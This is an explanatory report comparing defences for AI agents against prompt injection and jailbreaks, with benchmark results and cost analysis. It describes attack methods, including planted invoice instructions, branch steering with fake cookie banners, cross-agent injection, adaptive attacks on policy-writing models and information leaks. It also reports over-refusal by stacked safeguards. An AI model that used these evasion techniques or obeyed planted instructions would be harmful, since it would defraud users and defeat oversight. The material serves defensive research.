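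With GPT-4o as the model, Progent lowered AgentDojo's attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench (ASB), a similar collection of attacks on assistants with tools, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The share of ordinary tasks completed stayed about the same. Every proposed expansion of the policy was approved in these tests, to simulate a careless user. The first policy alone cut the AgentDojo rate to 2.5%. The attacks that still succeeded on ASB mostly used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Handwritten rules stopped all of these attacks, but writing them required knowing which tools to trust.

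### A plan written before the email is opened

Progent lets the assistant read the email and then checks what it does. CaMeL, a design from 2025, keeps the email away from the model that makes the decisions. It builds on a pattern that Willison proposed in 2023, with one model for planning and another for reading. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain how the parts work together. The planning model sees only Ana's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a complete program such as this:

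```
email = find_latest_email("invoice")
bill  = extract(email, ["account", "amount"])
pay(bill.account, bill.amount)
```

In the "extract" step, a second model with no access to tools reads the email and returns the two values. The hidden line may confuse this model, but it cannot make the assistant forward messages because the program has no step that sends mail. However, a false account number goes directly into the "pay" step.

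CaMeL can catch this with a separate check. The interpreter that runs the program records where each value came from and who may read it, and applies a policy before every tool call. The policy might block a payment to an account whose number appears only in an email.

The planning model writes the code that handles tool results without seeing any of them, so it has to know the format of every tool's results in advance and anticipate what the email might contain. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, CaMeL's developers reported that it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended assistant, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

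Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks that the system completed.

They also describe ways secrets can leak despite CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a program sets a public variable, "rich", to true, then changes it to false unless Ana's balance is above some threshold. The interpreter marks a variable as secret only when the program changes it. If her balance is high, the program skips the change, and "rich" stays public even though its value reveals something about her balance. An attacker can't write the plan, so they could exploit this only if the planning model produced a program with the right structure. The software that restarts CaMeL after a failure can also leak secrets. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one yes-or-no fact about a secret,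 and repeated attempts can reveal the rest.

Garby and colleagues built an alternative to CaMeL whose rules for tracking data come with a computer-checked proof. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL without policy checks, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 runs.

### Labels that restrict where information may go

FIDES, from Microsoft, also separates planning from reading. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) treats it and CaMeL as two versions of Willison's pattern. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time, using labels to decide what the planning model may see. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) give each piece of data an integrity label, which records whether it comes from a trusted source, and a confidentiality label, which lists who may read it.

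When the assistant combines two texts, only people who may read both may read the result. If Ana, her manager and the accounts office may read the invoice, and Ana, her manager and the bank may read her account details, the readers of a message that uses both are

{Ana, manager, accounts} ∩ {Ana, manager, bank} = {Ana, manager}.

For integrity, a single untrusted ingredient makes the whole result untrusted.

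Costa and colleagues use these labels to enforce two basic policies. An action with consequences, such as a payment, may run only if its inputs are trusted. A message may go out only if every recipient is allowed to read everything in it. Under the message policy, a hidden instruction can still influence the assistant but can't make it send Ana's pay details to a stranger.

A simple version of the payment policy would make the assistant nearly useless. Once the model had read the hotel's email, everything it wrote afterwards would count as untrusted, and the software would block the payment. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass that name to a tool, or have an isolated model extract details from the email into another variable. It could also get a yes or no answer about whether the email contains an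 invoice, since such an answer is too short to carry an instruction, but the published tests didn't include that option.

Ana's company still has to decide which parts of a payment must come from a trusted source. Requiring this for every part would stop the assistant from paying any emailed invoice, but requiring it only for the decision to pay would let the thief's account number through. A sensible compromise is to take the account number from the company's supplier register and let the amount come from the email. The thief then receives nothing, although a dishonest supplier could still inflate the bill.

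With GPT-4o and AgentDojo's strongest fixed attack, Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary assistant, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none with them. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes in that last test. The team excluded these after inspection, partly because they don't count attacks that only alter text. The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work:

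| Environment | Tasks completed, ordinary assistant | Ordinary assistant with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text recovered part of the loss everywhere except in travel, where the policies already allowed most actions and GPT-4o struggled to use the variables. OpenAI's o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, so some of the loss comes from the model and will shrink as models improve, while the rest comes from the policies.

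### One comparison on 629 attacks

These results come from different models and scoring choices, so they don't show which design is best. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) ran Progent, CaMeL and their own system on the same AgentDojo cases.

SecureClaw keeps private data and the power to act outside the program that runs the model. When the assistant reads Ana's invoice, a gateway stores the original and returns a reference number with a short summary, such as the vendor, amount and due date. The assistant uses these to propose a payment. A policy engine approves or rejects the complete request, including the recipient, the user and the invoice version. Its approval contains a keyed fingerprint of the request. A separate executor, the only component that can reach the bank, recalculates the fingerprint and pays only if it matches and the approval is unused. The payment therefore fails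 if the recipient changes after approval.

| System | Attacks that succeeded, of 629 | User's task completed under attack, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 198 (31.5%) | 297 (47.2%) | 68 (70.1%) |
| Progent | 24 (3.82%) | 337 (53.6%) | 59 (60.8%) |
| CaMeL | 0 | 195 (31.0%) | 29 (29.9%) |
| SecureClaw | 4 (0.64%) | 356 (56.6%) | 59 (60.8%) |

All three systems stopped most attacks. CaMeL stopped every one but completed only 29.9% of the ordinary tasks, compared with the 77% its developers reported using a stronger model. The SecureClaw paper, which reports this test, had to adapt the other two systems' code and used GPT-4o mini, a small model poorly suited to writing the complete programs CaMeL needs. That probably explains much of the gap. SecureClaw let four attacks through and CaMeL none, but a difference that large would arise by chance about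 one time in eight if the two were equally secure.

Ma and Schmid's other tests show why controlling actions isn't enough to protect private data. They used AgentLeak, a benchmark that also checks for secrets in the messages agents send each other and in their shared memory. Faramesh, which authorises actions but lets the model read everything, stopped all 2,000 attacks on ASB. On AgentLeak, secrets still leaked with Faramesh in 94.0% of attacked cases, the same as with no defence. With SecureClaw, they leaked in 3.2% of cases (16 of 496), and 15 of those leaks were in the final answer. In a smaller test, turning off SecureClaw's reference numbers brought back leaks between agents in 5 of 24 attacked cases, while turning off its control over actions brought back none.

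An assistant can still finish a task after one of its actions is blocked. When SecureClaw rejects a request, it suggests a safe alternative from a fixed list, such as saving a draft. On a sample of 50 ASB tasks, these suggestions raised the share completed from 70% to 86% without letting any attack through. SecureClaw's policy check took about 15 milliseconds on a local machine, much less than a typical model call.

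### When the attacker knows the policy

Most of these results come from attacks written before the defences existed. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks beat most detectors and trained defences that had done well on such tests, so adaptive attacks could beat these defences too. With Progent, however, an attacker must both persuade the model and make the harmful call fit the policy.

In June 2026, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* put Progent through such a test. The attack targeted Progent's weakest part, the language model that writes the policies. The planted text presented the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorised, in the hope that the model would add it to the permitted list.

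Progent cut the average success rate of a standard attack from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack's success rate was lower, at 2.6%, probably because wording mild enough to get past the policy-writing model was also less effective at getting the assistant to act.

This is encouraging but weak evidence. The test used one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to run the assistant and to write the policies. It covered eight user tasks in each of three environments, and in one of these no attack succeeded even without a defence. It used only one attack template. An attack that searched automatically for better wording, or that used only tools the policy already allowed, might succeed much more often. Progent's own developers had tried several adaptive attacks with GPT-4o, which succeeded about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time.

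In this setting, the defence required about 15 times as many model calls per task, because a model had to write the first policy and reconsider it as tool results arrived. The defence also reduced the share of user tasks completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%.

### Assistants that use a mouse and keyboard

All these designs depend on tools whose arguments make clear what an action will do. A payment tool, for example, has fields for the account and the amount, which a rule can check. Rules on arguments are of little use when an assistant operates a screen, because it specifies only the coordinates of a click, and the same click could approve a payment, delete a file or open an advertisement.

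Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to this kind of work. Their planning model has no access to the screen, so it has to write a plan in advance that covers every window and pop-up that might appear. At each step, a separate vision model identifies what is on the screen, and the program chooses among the plan's branches. Plans averaged 213 lines of code and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

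The CaMeL version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended assistant, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. CaMeL calls its planning model once, while FIDES calls it at every step and sends it the whole history each time. The two versions completed similar numbers of tasks, so the extra planning calls helped very little with long on-screen jobs.

Both lost a lot of ability. Of the 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed without the defence, the CaMeL version completed 28% on the first attempt. Given five attempts at each task, it completed 57% at least once, but someone would have to identify which attempt had worked.

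The fixed plan stops planted text from adding new actions, but an attacker can still influence which branch the program takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. Many plans include a step that looks for a cookie banner and closes it, so an attacker can design an advertisement to look like one. The vision model mistakes the advertisement for a banner, the program clicks it, and the browser opens the attacker's site. Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and using a second vision model as a check. Both defences failed against some attacks.

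A sandbox can limit the damage when the software can't check whether each click is safe. For the invoice, Ana's company could give the assistant a temporary virtual computer that contains the invoice and can reach only the payment site, through an account with a low spending limit. A wrong click could still pay the wrong person up to that limit, but it couldn't open her mailbox. A sandbox also suits assistants that run code, because a rule that allows a program to run doesn't control what the program then does. Copilot's sandbox failures are a reason to keep other valuable data out of the sandbox.

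### When one agent gives work to another

Companies increasingly divide tasks among specialised agents. In Ana's office, one agent might read invoices, another make payments, and a third coordinate the other two. Peters-Gill and colleagues found in October 2026 that protecting each agent separately with CaMeL doesn't protect the whole group.

In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A database agent retrieved the records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The coordinating agent correctly treated the records as untrusted. But it then included the summary in its request to a notification agent, which treated the entire request as coming from its own user. The notification agent's planning model read the planted instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the outsider.

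The problem extends beyond this example. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove that in any group of two or more agents where a tool returns untrusted data, some request will let that data change another agent's plan. The proof assumes only that agents can pass on what their tools return.

Multi-CaMeL separates each message into instructions and data. The coordinating agent might write "send the attached text to the attached recipient" and supply the text and recipient in variables that the next agent's planning model can't read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that includes a tool's output, and each value keeps the record of its origin when it moves between agents.

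They tested this on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using 949 attacked cases for each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL applied to each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. Every attack that succeeded against the separately protected agents had crossed from one agent to another in this way.

The results behind these averages differ widely between models. Without any of these defences, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. On a separate benchmark of ordinary professional tasks, putting CaMeL on each agent lowered the task success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average and 0.85 points for those two models.

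Based on these figures, the stricter design seems to make the strongest models substantially less useful while adding little security. But the attacks tested are old and static, and PromptArmor's harder office attacks succeeded against Claude Fable 5.2 in 10% of cases. A company could reserve the stricter design for agents that can move money or send data outside, and accept that those agents will be less useful.

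### Asking the user to approve

Every design here can fall back on human review. Progent requests approval when a policy needs to be expanded, SecureClaw can require confirmation for risky actions, and the Rule of Two calls for supervision when an agent has all three properties. How much this protects Ana depends on how often the software prompts her and what it shows her.

Asking the user to approve every tool call would remove most of the benefit of an assistant. Progent avoids this by automatically applying all updates that reduce permissions, and in the AgentDojo tests only 6% of policy updates needed approval. If Ana's assistant made 50 updates a day, she would see three requests daily, or about 690 in a working year of 230 days. If an attacker caused one of those requests, she would have to spot it after approving hundreds of harmless ones.

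There is little evidence on whether people do spot it. Costa and colleagues warn that repeated prompts lead to confirmation fatigue, where people approve without reading, but don't measure it. Ma and Schmid's test software can approve requests by simulating a user's click, so it provides no evidence about human attention either.

Shi and colleagues come closest, by comparing careful review with automatic approval. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, and removed inappropriate rules, no AgentDojo attack succeeded. When the software approved everything, 1.0% succeeded. On this benchmark, a completely inattentive user would therefore lose only a small part of Progent's protection, because the other rules provide most of it. But those attacks targeted the assistant. An attacker who expects a human check would write an email that makes the request look reasonable to Ana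 as well.

Even an attentive user can't check facts she doesn't know. Ana can probably tell whether €412 is right for her stay, but she has no reason to remember the hotel's account number. If the approval request shows only the payee's name and the amount, she would approve a payment to the thief's account. It would be more useful to tell her that the account differs from the one in the supplier register, and to ask her to call the hotel on a number that didn't come from the email.

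The company can also reduce the number of requests by making more actions reversible. The assistant could prepare payments during the day for Ana to review all at once in the evening, or the bank could hold transfers to new accounts for 24 hours.

### What these limits leave open

The false invoice passes through most of the controls because it leads to an action that Ana asked for. The four attacks that beat SecureClaw in the main comparison were all of this kind. In three, the assistant took a permitted action for a person the attacker had chosen, and in the fourth it made a permitted change to the wrong object. Ma and Schmid conclude that policies need to specify people and objects more precisely. A check against the supplier register would do this for payments, but many actions have no such register. If Ana asks for a summary of the hotel's emails and one of them gets the assistant to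 leave out a cancellation fee, no tool call is wrong and nothing private leaves the company. Progent and FIDES aren't designed to prevent this kind of harm.

Some tasks need the assistant to take instructions from a document. Ana might write "do what the finance team asks in this file", and the file might contain instructions to update her address and schedule two payments. CaMeL can't plan those steps before reading the file. FIDES could show the file to its planning model, but everything after that would count as untrusted and the policy would block the payments. Costa and colleagues found that in 44% of AgentDojo's banking tasks and 43% of its messaging tasks, the right actions depended on what the assistant read along the way, compared with 5% of its office tasks. A company can mark files from the finance team as trusted, provided outsiders can't edit them. No equivalent solution exists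 for a stranger's email, and *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* calls such tasks the deepest open problem in this area.

The remaining weakness is that the rules and labels may be wrong, and the code will enforce them anyway. According to the same paper, FIDES as deployed treats data with a missing label as trusted, so one forgotten label can let a stranger's text authorise a payment. Ma and Schmid tested similar mistakes in SecureClaw by leaving some private fields unprotected. With every field marked correctly, none of the protected values leaked in 496 attacked cases. When the software randomly missed about 1% of the fields, 18 cases leaked, and when it missed 10%, 65 did. Marking too many fields did much less harm: wrongly protecting up to 20% of the harmless fields caused no leaks, and the assistant still completed about 82% of its tasks.

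A company should therefore protect data by default and make exceptions where employees need them. It also has to list every tool that can have an effect, because a rule can only block the actions it checks. The attack on Atlassian's Rovo, for example, used a web tool that the administrator's setting did not turn off.

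## Do several layers protect better than the best single one?

Every control lets some failures through, so companies usually combine several. The combination can protect much better than the best single control if the controls fail on different cases. Controls that fail on the same cases add little protection, and in some experiments they also stopped the assistant from doing ordinary work.

### The multiplication argument

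Safety engineers call the use of several safeguards "defence in depth". They often picture it as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where a hazard can get through only if the holes line up. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that nuclear power plants rely on defence in depth and that OpenAI lists it among the core principles of its safety work.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that if layers fail independently, the chance that an attack passes all of them is the product of their miss rates. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 1%.

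Independence means that when one layer misses an attack, the other is no more likely to miss it too. Suppose Ana's company runs two classifiers on the hotel's email, both trained to spot commands. An injection worded like a colleague's polite request will probably pass both. If the layers miss shares *p* and *q* of the attacks, and *r* is the correlation between their misses, then

joint miss rate = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)).

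With *r* = 0, this is the simple product. When both miss rates are 10%, the square root is 0.09, so a correlation of 0.5 gives

0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%.

The second layer still nearly halves the miss rate, but 5.5 times as many attacks get through as multiplying the two layers' miss rates would predict. With a correlation of 1, both layers would miss exactly the same attacks, and the second would add no protection.

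This problem is older than language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were unrelated. Programmers with similar training had made similar mistakes on the same hard parts of the task.

### Seven layers around one model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, put seven layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023. An automated search then looked for prompts that would make the model answer 100 harmful requests. The layers ran in this order, and any layer that blocks could stop a request:

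1. A likelihood filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as a string of nonsense.
2. A token-anomaly statistic looks for unusual tokens without using a model.
3. Two probes, which count as two layers, read the guarded model's internal numbers, one at an early stage of its calculation and one in the middle.
4. A guard model, trained as a safety classifier, judges the prompt and later the answer.
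5. A refusal-priming prompt adds an instruction that makes the model more inclined to refuse.
6. A perturbation aggregator alters characters in several copies of the prompt, has the model answer each copy, and follows the majority on whether to refuse.

With no defence, the search got harmful answers to 74% of the requests. The guard model alone cut this to 3%, and the perturbation aggregator alone to 65%. None of the other five defences made a measurable difference.

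The guard model outperformed the others because it evaluates the request itself, while most of the others react to features that an attacker can change without changing the request. The likelihood filter blocked every prompt that ended in a machine-generated string of odd tokens, but none of the 100 fluent prompts from the search. The middle probe caught 89 of 100 plain harmful requests, but none of those that the search had wrapped in innocent-sounding sentences.

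The guard model's advantage also depended on the attacker. In a second attack, a language model rewrote each request until it seemed harmless. This attack made about a thirtieth as many attempts as the first search but succeeded against the guard model 19% of the time.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked each layer separately, then counted the requests that got through every one to estimate how the layers would perform together. They then attacked the assembled system and repeated the work on Llama 2, which refuses harmful requests more readily.

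| Layers | Attack success estimated from separate tests | Measured on the whole stack | Best single layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 1.7% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| Six without the guard model, Vicuna | 47.3% | 57.3% | 64.7% |
| Six without the guard model, Llama 2 | 1.3% | 6.3% | 5.3% |

In the first row, 7 of 300 attempts succeeded against the whole stack and 9 against the guard model alone, so the other six layers added no measurable protection. Without the guard model, the estimates were too optimistic for both models. The team also tested four pairs of layers on Vicuna, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, likewise found that layered filters are weaker when an attacker can work on them one at a time.

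Correlations between layers can also mislead, because a high one may reflect the difficulty of the test questions as much as a blind spot the layers share. Pairs of layers without the guard model had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, but two runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62. Some harmful requests are easier to get answered than others, and this difference in difficulty explained about 71% of the association between layers.

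The study covers only jailbreaks that a user attempts in a single message, so its percentages don't apply to planted emails or tool calls. None of the seven layers resembles an access check. The study's methods still apply to assistants that use retrieval. A company should test attacks on the whole system, because scores for individual layers can overstate its strength, and should check whether each layer changes any outcomes. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 attack prompts through each layer, four of the seven let at least 770 reach the model unchanged.

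### Layers that differ in kind

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested layers that check an agent's proposed actions on 560 actions that should be blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of them. Together they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.43 between their errors. A set of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but the patterns and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

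Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

*n* = ln(joint miss rate) / ln √(*pq*).

By this measure, the two judges counted as about 1.3 layers, and the patterns plus one judge as about 2.1. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since a pair from OpenAI and DeepSeek counted as about 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar result for panels that evaluate text, where nine models supplied about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. Using a different model for each layer is sensible, because a text that fools one layer could also fool another that uses the same model, but different chat models still make many of the same mistakes.

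The patterns work differently from the judges, but they check the same text and have gaps of their own. They missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud systems, which they did not target. On another team's collection, the overlap between their misses and a judge's was about halfway between complete overlap and what would be expected if the misses were independent. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the layers.

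An access rule differs more from a text classifier than a second text classifier would, because it uses different information. A thief who emails Ana a false invoice can keep rewording it until it passes two text classifiers, since both read the email. Rewording has no effect on a rule that checks the account number against the supplier register. The thief would have to change the register or find a harmful action that the rule permits.

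A joint miss rate is an average over a fixed mix of attacks, but a determined attacker looks for whatever both layers miss. Even very different layers can miss the same problem. For example, a text classifier and an access rule would both pass the wiki's outdated hotel limit every time.

*DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared combinations of defences on AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the assistant. With no defence, fixed attacks succeeded 13.3% of the time. Pairs of defences that only marked, rewrote or filtered text lowered the rate to 7.1% on average. Pairs that combined one of these defences with a limit on tools or a check on proposed actions lowered it to 1.7%. In both groups, the assistant completed fewer tasks with the pair than with the better of its two defences alone.

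Text defences may add little against a persistent attacker if a strong rule is already in place. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) simulated an assistant whose tool calls had to match the user's task. Adding marked text and an injection detector cut the success rate of single attacks from 4% to almost zero. These defences made no difference against an attacker with 25 attempts, who succeeded in 8% of cases, or against a fully hijacked model, which succeeded in 23%. The remaining attacks used permitted actions, such as writing a false report. The extra layers also lowered the share of ordinary tasks completed from 98% to 93%.

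The simulation assumes that text defences weaken with repeated attempts. The team's calibration tests with real models did not fully support this, so the simulation may understate the value of these defences. In the simulation, human approval of the most severe actions added no protection because the rules had already blocked all the harmful ones. Asking the person to also review less severe actions whenever the assistant had read untrusted text cut the hijacked model's success rate from 23% to 9%.

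### Four boundary controls around six agents

Layers can also help by covering different attack routes. Paul and Nandy (2026) tested this in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML. They used six agents that analyse financial documents. One agent coordinates the work, and the others retrieve files, run code, analyse data, check compliance and write the output.

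They tried 14 kinds of attack with 50 texts each, first against agents whose only protection was their written instructions. They then added four controls at the boundaries between agents and tools:

- **Message signing** attaches a cryptographic signature and a record of earlier contributors to every message between agents.
- **Sanitisation** checks the format and length of each message and uses a classifier to look for instructions.
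- **Privilege scoping** gives each agent access only to the tools its role requires.
- **Anomaly detection** looks for unusual patterns in the messages, such as an unexpected recipient.

| Control added | Attacks in user input | In tool outputs | In messages between agents | On the coordinator | All 14 attacks, weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% | 31.2% |
| Message signing | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% | 21.0% |
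| Sanitisation | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% | 18.1% |
| Privilege scoping | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% | 26.1% |
| Anomaly detection | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% | 21.7% |
| All four | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall fall from 31.2% to 4.2% with the four controls together. Averaging the 14 attacks equally gives the same starting figure but a final figure of 3.2%, and the paper does not explain the difference. Both final figures are far below the 18.1% left by sanitisation, the best single control.

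Most of the gain from combining controls comes from covering different attacks. Message signing nearly eliminated attacks in messages between agents but did nothing about tool outputs, while sanitisation did the reverse. The results are less informative about whether the controls fail independently. If they did, the separate results would predict success rates of 6.6% for attacks in tool outputs and 1.3% for attacks on the coordinator. The measured rates were 4.6% and 3.4%, but each difference amounts to only a few attacks.

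The texts were not adapted to the combined controls, and the models date from 2024. The effect of message signing is also surprisingly large, given that a valid signature only identifies the agent that sent a message, and an agent that has followed a planted instruction can still sign its output. The paper does not report how many ordinary tasks the system completed with all four controls, so their full effect on ordinary work is unknown.

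### How layers get in each other's way

Each extra layer can block harmless requests as well as attacks. If seven layers each wrongly block 2% of requests and their errors are independent, together they block

1 − 0.98^7 ≈ 13%.

Layers refuse fewer harmless requests in total when their mistakes overlap, because several layers wrongly blocking the same request cause only one refusal. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested each layer separately on 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. Of these, 60 prompts drew a refusal from at least one layer, compared with about 81 expected if the layers had refused independently.

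The full stack refused 83 prompts. Some layers changed the text that the model or later layers received, so these included 23 prompts that no layer had refused on its own. The guard model alone had refused only 26, and the other six layers had added no measurable protection. On a separate set of 400 harmless prompts chosen to provoke false refusals, the full stack refused 398. Ordinary office questions would trigger far fewer refusals, but the test shows that estimates from separate layers can be badly wrong.

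Assistants that use tools can suffer the same kind of damage. Chen and colleagues tested stacks of up to four defences. They then wrote attacks tailored to three of the stacks and replayed those attacks on an undefended assistant.

| Stack | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Tailored attacks that succeeded | The same tailored attacks with no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
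| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | | |
| Delimiters and a tool limit | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8.0% | 18.0% |
| Action checker and a text cleaner | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11.0% | 44.0% |
| Text marking, two text cleaners and an action checker | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% | 14.0% |

The four-layer stack looked perfect against fixed attacks because the assistant could hardly do anything, completing only 2 of 40 ordinary tasks. The team traced 30 of the 38 failed tasks to interactions between layers and six to a single layer. Tailored attacks succeeded against the stack as often as against the delimiters and tool limit.

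In related tests, text marking added symbols to a file's ID, so the file tool reported that the file did not exist. In another task, the assistant had to copy the title "Help me" into a document. The marking made the title long enough for a text cleaner to examine, and the cleaner deleted "Help" as a suspected instruction.

Engineers can repair many of these faults without removing a layer. When the team preserved the record of where cleaned text came from, the four-layer stack completed 35% of tasks, and fixed attacks still never succeeded. The team's other rules include keeping the user's original request for every later check, never rewriting file IDs, and cleaning only text from outside. A coding agent that followed these rules repaired six two-layer stacks, raising the share of ordinary tasks completed from 66.7% to 100%, though each stack faced at most eight tasks.

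Error messages can weaken a stack too. If a message reveals that the input filter rejected a request, the attacker knows which part of the text to change and can move on to the next layer once the message changes. McKenzie and colleagues recommend making all refusals look alike. They also recommend running every check even after one has rejected the request, so that the response time doesn't reveal which layer rejected it.

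This matters most when the attacker is the user. A stranger who emails Ana usually can't see her assistant's replies, though the stranger may be able to practise on another account with the same product. Identical refusals also make things harder for honest users, since Ana can't correct an expense claim if she doesn't know what was wrong with it. The company could explain refusals based on ordinary business rules, such as needing a receipt, but give a general message for security checks and log the details for its security team.

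### Measuring what one layer adds

A layer's own accuracy is a poor guide to its value in a stack. In Yang's tests, extra patterns for cloud systems cut the pattern layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges had missed. Yang also tried adding one layer to each of the four possible panels of three judges. Across the four panels, the original patterns caught 86 actions that the panels had failed to stop, while a fourth judge caught 22. These totals count a request for human review as a failure to stop the action, and the patterns' lead was smaller when Yang counted it as a success.

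Engineers can measure a layer's effect by running the same tests with and without it, but the result depends on how they remove it. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examines a gateway for tool calls with several stages. Switching off one stage changed between 12 and 674 decisions, depending on how it was switched off. The gateway blocks a call if something goes wrong, so a missing stage could itself cause some calls to fail. The paper recommends also replacing the stage with one that always gives the same verdict. Ana's company could replace a filter with one that approves everything, then count both the attacks and the ordinary tasks whose outcomes change.

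## How should effort and cost be divided among the layers?

To decide whether a layer is worth buying, a company has to estimate how much money the layer would save by stopping attacks and how much it would lose by disrupting ordinary tasks. The answer depends on which controls the company already has, because a control that looks excellent on its own can be worth less than it costs once another is in place.

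### What a control costs

Computing is the easiest cost to measure and often a small one. Anthropic got the extra computing for its weapons filter down to roughly 1% of the model's own. Wrongly stopped requests can cost far more. Suppose Ana's company has 200 employees who each make 5 requests a day on 230 working days, or 230,000 requests a year. A screen that wrongly stops 1% of them stops 2,300. If each one wastes ten minutes of an employee's time at €45 an hour, the yearly cost is

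2,300 × €7.50 = €17,250.

A check that delays every request by half a second would waste about 32 hours a year, or roughly €1,400. One approval prompt per employee per day, at 20 seconds each, would take about 256 hours a year and cost €11,500. Strict designs such as CaMeL also leave some ordinary tasks unfinished.

The cost of engineering and upkeep is harder to estimate. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* (2026) lists integration, policy tuning, review procedures and record-keeping as part of this work. HOL, which sells a control of this kind, predicts that developers will switch off a validator within a week if it blocks legitimate actions. It advises first running a new validator in report-only mode, which records what it would have blocked without blocking anything. HOL offers no measurements to support this, but such a trial is cheap and shows the company deploying the validator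 how often it raises false alarms.

### Who can buy each layer

Only the model's developer can do most of the training. The other safety controls a company can buy depend on whether it builds its own assistant or subscribes to a finished one.

| Layer | Customer of a finished assistant | Company building on a rented model |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Takes the models the vendor offers | Chooses the model |
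| Input screening | Relies on the vendor | Rents or runs a detector |
| Access to data | Sets permissions and labels | Builds the check into the search |
| Tool calls | Switches tools and connections on or off | Writes the rules |
| Output filtering | Relies mostly on the vendor | Rents or runs a filter |
| Display | Relies on the vendor | Writes the display code |

Microsoft sells access to Prompt Shields, its injection detector, to companies that build their own assistants. Copilot customers can set sensitivity labels and permissions, but only Microsoft could fix the image leaks, which it did on its own servers. They get the most for their money by correcting careless sharing and keeping pages up to date.

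A company that builds on a rented model can add several defences against outsiders who plant text in emails or web pages, without retraining the model. For this type of attacker, Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list labels of origin, lists of permitted sources, isolation of untrusted text, filtering at retrieval and least privilege. They list refusal training for a different attacker, the user who types hostile prompts.

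### Expected loss

For each type of failure *i*, let *f* be the number of times a year it would happen without the controls, *h* the average harm, and *s* the share of cases that pass every layer. The expected yearly loss is

*L* = Σ *f*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ.

A new control is worth

(*L* without it − *L* with it) − its full yearly cost,

where both values of *L* include everything already installed.

The next table applies this to Ana's assistant, which can search, send mail and file expense claims. **All the figures are invented.** Each percentage is the share of one type of failure that gets past a control, so lower is better. The frequencies already account for the rented model's own resistance.

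| Failure | Yearly loss | Access check | Tool limits | Page reviews | Output filter | Input screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An employee sees a restricted file | 100 × €2,000 = €200,000 | 5% | 100% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| The assistant obeys a planted instruction | 4 × €30,000 = €120,000 | 100% | 10% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| The assistant takes a mistaken action | 150 × €200 = €30,000 | 100% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
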